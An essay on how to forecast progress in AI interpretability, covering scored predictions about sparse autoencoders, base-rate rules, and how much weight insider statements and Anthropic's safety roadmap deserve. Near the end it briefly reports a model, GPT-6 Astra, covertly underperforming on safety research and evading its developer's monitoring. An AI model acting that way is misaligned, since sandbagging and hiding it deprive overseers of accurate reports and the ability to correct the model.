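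Casper then scored the paper against his expectations. For each result to which he had given probability p, the paper gained 1 − p if it achieved the result and lost p if it did not. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total of −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed.

This score is the number of results achieved, 3, minus the number his probabilities implied, 3.74. If the ten results were independent, chance would typically move the count by about one in either direction, so a shortfall of 0.74 is weak evidence of disappointment. The score also doesn't measure how good a forecaster Casper was. A standard measure for that is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always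 answers 50% scores 0.25. Casper's ten predictions score about 0.02, which is excellent, although the three nearly certain ones made a good score easier to get.

Manifold traders bet on whether anyone would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten accomplishments on the same list within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet (*Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*). Three had clearly happened already, so at least five of the seven hard results were still needed. If the results are treated as independent, Casper's probabilities give a single paper about a 1 in 1,600 chance of achieving this. The market showed 16% when it had 15 traders, and it resolved NO. A year of work by several laboratories would raise the chance above that of a single paper, but 16% still looks high.

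In October 2024 Casper sorted interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. Researchers offer an interpretation without testing it.
2. They use the interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirm it.
3. They do a useful kind of task, but in a toy setting or on hand-picked examples.
4. They do a useful task at least as well as people can with other methods.
5. They show that a tool reduces danger from AI more than it helps make AI more capable.

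Casper thought researchers had barely reached the fourth tier and had not reached the fifth. His best example of useful work was the AlphaZero study with the four grandmasters. The tiers would make better forecasting questions than a date for "solving" the field, because researchers can show what they have done at each tier, at least up to the fourth.

He also made eight new predictions about the next sparse autoencoder paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time every result had to be competitive with other methods. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour represented in the autoencoder's training data. He gave 10% to 20% to each of the other seven, such as discovering new ways to attack a model or detecting unusual inputs.

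The probabilities add up to 165%, so Casper expected the paper to achieve 1.65 of the eight results on average. Shah, of Google DeepMind, thought the total should be well under 100% for a paper from his company. If his team achieved any one of these results, he wrote, it would probably publish without waiting for more. Its next paper might also report a negative result, or something unrelated to practical uses. He recommended predicting what would happen by a certain date, because what goes into "the next paper" depends on how a team happens to divide up its work.

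Another commenter defended Casper's total, arguing that the next big paper wouldn't be a negative result. Five months later, Shah and his colleagues published a negative result from the harmful-intent experiment. If that counts as the next big paper, it scores −1.65 by Casper's rule because it achieved none of the eight results. Otherwise, as Shah argued, someone has to decide which paper counts.

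Casper was also too hopeful about a forecast on Metaculus, where Nanda had asked whether sparse autoencoders would beat other methods on a practical task within the next year. Casper thought the forecast of 63% was too low, because he inferred from Nanda's choice of question that Google DeepMind was already working on such uses. He was right about that, but simpler methods mostly did better, so knowing what the laboratory was attempting was a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

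### Why the past is a poor guide

Forecasters would ideally count how often similar projects have succeeded, but nobody has thoroughly explained a large trained network, and each comparison with another science leaves out something important. The sceptic whose remarks open *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought the work of 2023 was far from useful, but admitted it is hard to be very confident "that a new field won't work".

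The methods worth forecasting also change. Sparse autoencoders were the field's leading method in 2024, but by December 2026 the two teams that had done most to develop them had changed direction. A forecast about sparse autoencoders could therefore be right and still be a poor guide to interpretability as a whole. New methods can also appear suddenly. Natural language autoencoders were introduced in May 2026 and soon became one of the best tools for finding planted flaws. A forecaster who extended the trend in sparse autoencoders would have missed this.

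AI agents may make past rates of progress even less relevant. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude found a 2010 paper on a related problem and turned its algorithm, which the experiment's supervisor had never heard of, into a better way of running a sparse autoencoder. The improvement was a few percentage points on artificial data, and it was still unclear whether it would carry over to language models. Agents can speed up work when there is a score to improve, but forecasters don't know how much of the remaining work has one.

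### The time-so-far rule

When people know almost nothing about a project except its age, they can use a simple rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised in 1993. Suppose the project has run for T years and will eventually succeed, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere between its start and its success. It will succeed within the next t years only if today falls in the last t/(T + t) of that whole period. The probability is therefore

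P(success within t years) = t/(T + t).

A project that has run for seven years has an even chance of finishing in the next seven. For the four years to the end of 2030, the rule gives very different answers depending on when the clock starts:

| What the forecaster counts as the project | Years so far | Chance of success in the next four |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting features from language models with sparse autoencoders | 3 | 4/7 = 57% |
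| Mechanistic interpretability | about 7 | 4/11 = 36% |
| Explaining the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring diagram | 40 | 4/44 = 9% |
| Neuroscience | about 100 | 4/104 = 4% |

These rows are reference classes, sets of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely a new case is. The choice of class affects the estimate much more than the formula does. Someone who thinks of interpretability as a young branch of computer science gets 36%, and someone who thinks of it as the latest attempt to understand a nervous system gets 4%. The choice depends largely on how much interpretability researchers benefit from having complete access to what they study, which neuroscientists lack.

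Calendar time may also be the wrong unit. Suppose the next four years bring three times as much interpretability research as all the years so far, because more people join and AI agents do much of the work. If T and t measure research instead of years, the rule gives 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. That is hard to believe, partly because three times as much research would probably include many repeated attempts at the same easy problems.

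The rule also assumes that the project will eventually succeed. If there is only a 50% chance that thorough understanding is achievable at all, the 36% falls to 18%. Its estimates are especially optimistic for new projects. When mechanistic interpretability was a year old, the rule would have given an 80% chance of success within four years, but researchers did not come close.

Forecasters who know something about a project can arrive at a different probability from the rule's. In 2024 Metaculus' *By 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* showed a 30% chance that scientists would simulate the worm well enough to satisfy leading neuroscientists. The wiring diagram was then 38 years old, so the rule gives 6/(38 + 6), or 14%. The 112 forecasters may have known about better recordings and simulations, or they may have been too hopeful.

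### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to split success into steps, estimate each one, and multiply. The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Suppose the goal is for researchers to predict most of what a leading language model does from its internals by the end of 2030:

- The probability that most of the model's computation has a structure people or their tools can describe is 0.6.
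- If it does, the probability that researchers develop methods that capture this structure across a whole model by 2030 is 0.3.
- If they develop such methods, the probability that the resulting predictions pass tests set by other people by then is 0.7.

The product, 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7, is about 13%. Each number after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. A method good enough to capture a whole model would probably do well on tests too, so 0.7 can be reasonable even for someone who thinks researchers would almost certainly fail such tests today.

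The 13% estimate is much less precise than it looks. If all three numbers are 0.15 too high, the product falls to 4%, and if all three are 0.15 too low, it rises to 29%. Adding steps also tends to make any project look hopeless. Five further requirements that each seem 90% likely would reduce 13% to 7%, even if someone who had met the first three would almost certainly meet the others. Forecasters can also underestimate the chance of success by forgetting other routes to it. If some unforeseen method had a 10% chance of working whenever this route failed, the total would be about 21%.

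The calculation is more useful for finding out why people disagree. Someone as hopeful about methods as Gao might replace 0.3 with 0.6 and get 25%, while someone closer to Nanda's view might choose 0.1 and get 4%. Their forecasts would differ by a factor of six even if they agreed on everything else. New evidence about whether methods work on whole models would then do more to settle their disagreement than another discussion of whether networks have any structure.

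### What expertise adds

Experts know more about each of these steps than other people do, but research on forecasting gives little reason to expect them to name the right year. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He reported in 2005 that the experts were less accurate than simple statistical rules that extended past trends, and hardly more accurate about their own subjects than about others. In later forecasting tournaments, he found that some people do forecast consistently well. They tend to draw on several kinds of evidence and to change their estimates often, by small amounts.

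In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence and found a similar problem. The experts' dates were much like everyone else's, and both groups tended to choose a date 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala argued that expertise helps most when people get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, neither of which was possible for people predicting human-level AI.

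So far, superforecasters have not solved the problem of forecasting AI. Their skill at weighing evidence helps less when there are few similar cases. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts usually make similar forecasts, and in an earlier study both groups underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks.

Interpretability researchers learn within weeks whether an experiment worked or a feature behaved as they expected, and Casper's forecasts for one paper were very good. But none of them has seen interpretability solved, so they have had no practice at predicting when it will be. Their judgement is most useful on questions like whether a method that works on a four-layer model will work on a much larger one next year, and much less useful on whether people will fully decode neural networks by 2028.

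## How much weight a laboratory insider's word deserves

Few people can check a result about Claude's internals for themselves. They mostly hear about such results from insiders, people whose employers build AI models or sell interpretability work and who may have seen unpublished evidence. An insider's opinion can reflect any of four things:

- private evidence, such as failed experiments, unreleased models or incidents inside the company
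- skill at judging what a result means
- a stake in the answer, which could be money, a reputation or a favourite method
- colleagues who share the same view

An insider's private evidence and skill are reasons for belief, but a stake in the outcome is a reason for caution, and like-minded colleagues can make one opinion look like many. When a host from Sequoia Capital asked Ho how possible it was to understand a large language model, he replied, "I'm very biased, but I think it's very, very possible." His main reason was that researchers can measure everything inside a network, and anyone can evaluate that argument without trusting him. He gave almost no reasons for predicting success in 2028, so listeners have to rely on his skill and whatever he has seen at Goodfire, while allowing for his stake.

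### Five sources of evidence

In a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between experts who disagree. The novice can't settle the question directly, because that would take the expertise they lack. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence they could use instead:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other side
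2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments of the experts by people able to judge them, including through degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman thought a novice could sometimes notice that one expert had answered the other's objections, even without following the technical details. But he warned that quick, smooth replies may show only skill in debate. Interpretability offers better evidence, because outsiders can repeat some of the experiments on open models. Readers need the other kinds of evidence more when claims concern closed models or unpublished work.

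Neutral assessments are hard to find because the field is small and people move between employers. Ho said that Goodfire had recruited the founder of Google DeepMind's interpretability team; Cammarata, who had worked closely with Chris Olah at OpenAI; and Lee Sharkey, the lead author of the 2025 review of the field's open problems. Olah worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. The people best able to judge these researchers may be their former colleagues, competitors or investors.

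### What one statement is worth

A made-up example shows how a stake affects the value of a statement. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company's interpretability tools find most of the problems in its models. The odds are 1 to 4. An insider who gains if people believe in the tools now says that they work. You estimate that this person would say so with probability 90% if it were true and 60% if it were false. To update the odds, multiply them by the ratio of the two probabilities:

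(1/4) × (0.90/0.60) = 0.375.

Odds of 0.375 to 1 are a probability of 0.375/1.375, or 27%.

Suppose the insider says instead that the tools don't work. People rarely talk down their own products, so you put the probability of this statement at 5% if the tools work and 30% if they don't:

(1/4) × (0.05/0.30) = 1/24.

That is a probability of 4%. Silence is informative too:

| What the insider says | Probability if the tools work | Probability if they don't | Your new estimate |
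|---|---|---|---|
| They work | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Nothing | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| They don't work | 5% | 30% | 4% |

The optimistic statement raises your estimate by only seven percentage points because you would often have heard it even if it were false. A reviewer with no stake who saw the same evidence might say "they work" with probability 80% if it were true and 20% if it were false. Hearing the same statement from that reviewer would raise your estimate from 20% to 50%.

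The pessimistic statement is informative only because the insider knows something. If they had no private evidence and no special skill, they would be equally likely to say "they don't work" whether or not it was true, and you should stay at 20%. You also have to identify the person's interests correctly, because a researcher who criticises a method after moving to a rival one may no longer be speaking against their interest.

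### Ten colleagues with the same evidence

Suppose ten people at the company say that the tools work. If each had separate evidence as good as the first person's, you would multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, and your estimate would rise from 20% to 94%. But if all ten are relying on the same internal test, a misleading test would mislead all of them. Their statements together multiply the odds by 1.5 only once, and your estimate is still 27%.

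Extra colleagues can help a little by catching each other's mistakes. Suppose the test has a 90% chance of looking good if the tools work and a 60% chance if they don't, and each colleague independently misreports the result one time in ten. One favourable report raises your estimate that the tools work from 20% to 26%. Ten favourable reports raise it to 27%, and further reports can't raise it higher because ten already leave almost no doubt about how the test came out. Goldman similarly argued that when followers believe whatever their guru believes, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word.

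Hiring has a similar effect. People who think networks can't be understood seldom apply to a company founded to understand them, so Goodfire's employees would probably agree that the goal is achievable whether or not it is.

Amodei and Ho both gave hopeful dates in 2025, but their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than one statement alone, because their views were not formed independently. Amodei's company, Anthropic, had invested in Ho's company, Goodfire, and Ho thought it was Anthropic's first investment in any company. Amodei thanked Olah and Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, for comments on drafts of his essay. Ho then cited the essay in his interview and said that Goodfire saw the matter "very similarly". Both men also relied on many of the same results from sparse autoencoders.

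Someone is closer to being an independent second source if they have different evidence and would have published the opposite result if they had found it. inneratom-ai, who reported several results against the claims about clean neurons, fits that description better than another Goodfire employee would.

### Who gains from which answer

Goodfire needs customers and investors to believe that interpretability will work. After Ho predicted success in 2028, one of the Sequoia hosts joked that it would be "just in time for your next round of funding". In November 2026, a month after Cammarata's essay, The Information reported on talks between Goodfire and OpenAI. If most neurons are already readable, people who know how to read them are worth more to a company like OpenAI. But OpenAI might have been interested because its own researchers examined the work and thought it was right, so the talks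 alone don't show whether outsiders should believe the essay.

Anthropic can benefit both from reports that interpretability is going well and from warnings that it is too far behind. In 2025 Amodei wrote that the company would try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that have to explain their decisions. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press reported was the largest stock market listing on record, and employees who own shares benefit if investors think the company understands its models well. But Amodei also used the lack of understanding to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

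A public listing may make some of a laboratory's statements more reliable, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about important facts. The risk of a lawsuit offers less protection against overconfident forecasts, since companies routinely warn that their forecasts may be wrong.

Critics also have a stake in the outcome. Hendrycks favours studying patterns across many neurons, which looks better if the study of small parts fails. Hilton's organisation pursues a much stricter kind of understanding than Goodfire does. Nanda leads a team that gave up ambitious interpretability, so a breakthrough by someone else would make that decision look worse. His employer also competes with both Anthropic and OpenAI. This matters even if they are all sincere, because people who have spent years on one approach tend to notice the faults in other approaches more easily. Cammarata's own research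 looks more valuable if his 90% is right, and Hilton's does if his 0.01% is right.

### Scoring aims and predictions

You can only judge a forecaster by their predictions, and many of the best-known dates in interpretability are goals. A team can sensibly aim for something that has a 10% chance of success, and missing it reveals little about the team's judgement. Someone who predicts the same thing is claiming that it will probably happen.

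Amodei gave both an aim and a prediction in the same essay. The aim was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The prediction was that he "would bet strongly" on it becoming, on the field's current trajectory, a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, that is, by some time between 2030 and 2035. The prediction may involve a higher standard than the aim, but the gap between the dates suggests that he didn't regard 2027 as his best guess.

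| Statement from 2025 | Kind | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: reliably detect most model problems | Aim | 2027 | Not yet due, but far off on published tests |
| Amodei: reliable diagnosis of even very advanced AI | Prediction | 2030–2035 | Too early to score |
| Amodei: such tests will "likely" be a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models | Prediction | None | Partly right |
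| Ho: "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" | Prediction | 2028 | Not yet due, and has no criteria |

"By 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end. If it means the start, Anthropic has less than a month left. In its best published auditing result, its agent missed the planted motive at least 85% of the time. That is a long way from detecting "most" problems, though Anthropic may have better tools that it hasn't described.

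Amodei's longer prediction will be hard to score even in 2035. He didn't specify how reliable a diagnosis had to be, and he made the prediction conditional on the field's trajectory, which has since changed. If the prediction proves wrong, he could reasonably point out that the two leading teams, including his own, turned to other work.

Amodei's expectation about testing has held up better. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, and that evidence from it appears in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. But those methods are not the "brain scan" he had in mind. A chief executive also has a large say in how his company tests its models, so this prediction was easier to get right than one about a scientific discovery.

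Ho's prediction is bolder. The host asked whether and when people would confidently understand a network's features, circuits, patterns and weights. Ho said "hold me to this" and named 2028. But he also thought success might require new ideas about the basic units of a model's computation and might not look like what the host had described, so people could disagree about whether it had happened. A few minutes earlier, he had joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong his predictions were.

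Ho's description of the present is easier to judge. He told Sequoia Capital that the field had come to understand superposition and had mostly resolved it, crediting sparse autoencoders. He acknowledged that the method had "all sorts of problems" and gave only a partial map of a model. Even so, "mostly" now looks too strong, since later results have counted against sparse autoencoders and Ho's colleague Cammarata has returned to single neurons.

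### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap offers a longer record. It is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates and some with a stated level of confidence. Anthropic moves old goals to an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals*, along with notes on what happened to them. The table shows the main goals whose outcomes it had reported by October 2026:

| Goal | Original target | Stated confidence | Outcome |
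|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and begin ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| Analyse what an extremely secure working environment would need | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Counted as done on 8 July |
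| Match the jailbreaks found by outside participants | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Alignment assessments, parts using interpretability | 1 October 2026 | Moderate | Retired on 19 October |
| Alignment assessments, other parts | 1 October 2026 | High | Retired on 19 October |

The jailbreak goal is a good example of a prediction people can score. Anthropic said in advance that it would compare its internal method with all the jailbreaks outsiders had found through a programme that pays for them. It then tested an automated system on eight questions against three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this goal but finished it almost three months early.

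The alignment goal had no comparable test. Anthropic said it would aim to use interpretability to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", but didn't specify how much would be enough. In its closing note, Anthropic reports that interpretability evidence now appears regularly, which shows that staff use the tools. It doesn't say which problems the tools revealed that behavioural tests had missed, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic met the most important part of the goal.

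Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, probably with deliberately misaligned models, and later admitted that it had done so less extensively than intended. It had also warned in February that interpretability work on new models might not be finished before their release. Overall, "partly achieved" seems a fair score, and moderate confidence was reasonable for the interpretability work.

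The word "retired" obscures the fact that Anthropic removed the goal 18 days after its target date, so the goal never appears as missed. The company says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious merely because it "simply can't execute", and it said it removed this one to reconsider which alignment goals are most effective. Outsiders cannot check that reason. As of 19 October, the roadmap had no dated alignment goal, yet Anthropic still listed systematic alignment audits among what it expected to have in place by the time AI could automate the work of large research teams. It thought AI could plausibly do that as soon as early 2027.

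Anthropic says in the roadmap that the goals may change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that they are "public goals" but not "commitments". That distinction matters to someone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic, but even goals a company is free to drop can show whether its stated confidence is accurate.

That record is good so far, but Anthropic graded every goal itself, and most of the goals were tasks its staff could finish by working on them. An organisation can be very good at predicting when it will finish a report and still have little idea when researchers will understand a neural network.

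### Outside reviewers with inside access

Letting outside reviewers see private evidence is one way to check the claims of insiders who have a stake in them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive.

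METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what such access can achieve. It concerns how fast Anthropic is improving its models, not interpretability, but there too outsiders had to trust a company's account of its own work. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the project and held about 15 interviews. They also studied internal benchmark results, computing power and staffing, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

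METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

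The reviewers could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August 2026 the company's public Risk Report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it omitted important uncertainty about whether the figure was below two.

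METR also disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, so insiders can evidently misjudge even their own experience.

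But the public still can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and report which of them depended on redacted material, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement about what it means. Even complete access would not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

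A review without redactions isn't necessarily more informative. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The later team saw far more but could publish a smaller share of what it saw.

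Reviewers have interests of their own. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. But reviewers still depend on the company for access, and one who embarrasses it may worry about not being invited back.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Readers would still have to trust reviewers not to lie, but would no longer have to rely on their judgment on difficult questions of interpretation. They could also tell careful reviewers from overly friendly ones. Cotra thinks most of companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, and would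 rather see reviewers produce new evidence than check those claims.

Interpretability would suit this kind of review. A reviewer inside Anthropic could count how many real problems the company's interpretability tools found before a model's release, how many of those the behavioural tests missed, and how many alarms were false. The reviewer could then judge whether Anthropic met the part of its retired goal that outsiders cannot assess. Anthropic could probably also publish these counts more easily than evidence about research speed, because a count of missed problems would do little to help competitors build better models.

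### The case for listening to insiders

Discounting every insider with a stake would mean ignoring most of the people who know the subject. Ho's optimism may come from having founded an interpretability company, but he may equally have founded it because he was already optimistic. His stake is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

Insiders also often know first, and in two cases the best evidence was inside the company. In August, Anthropic's staff were considering the possibility that their research had more than doubled in speed, and the public learned of this in November. Outsiders would also have found it very hard to discover GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research from ordinary use.

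Companies sometimes publish such evidence even when it makes them look worse. OpenAI reported Astra's behaviour, including the failure of its own monitoring. The researchers who built sparse language models said how expensive the models were. Ho volunteered in a promotional interview that Goodfire hadn't "quite cracked" precise edits to a model without side effects. His admission is more credible than his prediction of 2028, because a company selling interpretability gains nothing obvious from making it and he was describing work his staff had already tried.

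Companies can also have a motive for admitting failures. Reporting small ones may win trust for a company's larger claims, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for taking risks seriously. But a false admission would be a risky way to earn trust, especially when outsiders can check part of it. Google DeepMind's researchers published their negative results on sparse autoencoders after spending much of a year on the method. Anyone who dismissed them because of their employer would have missed some of the best early evidence against the field's leading method.
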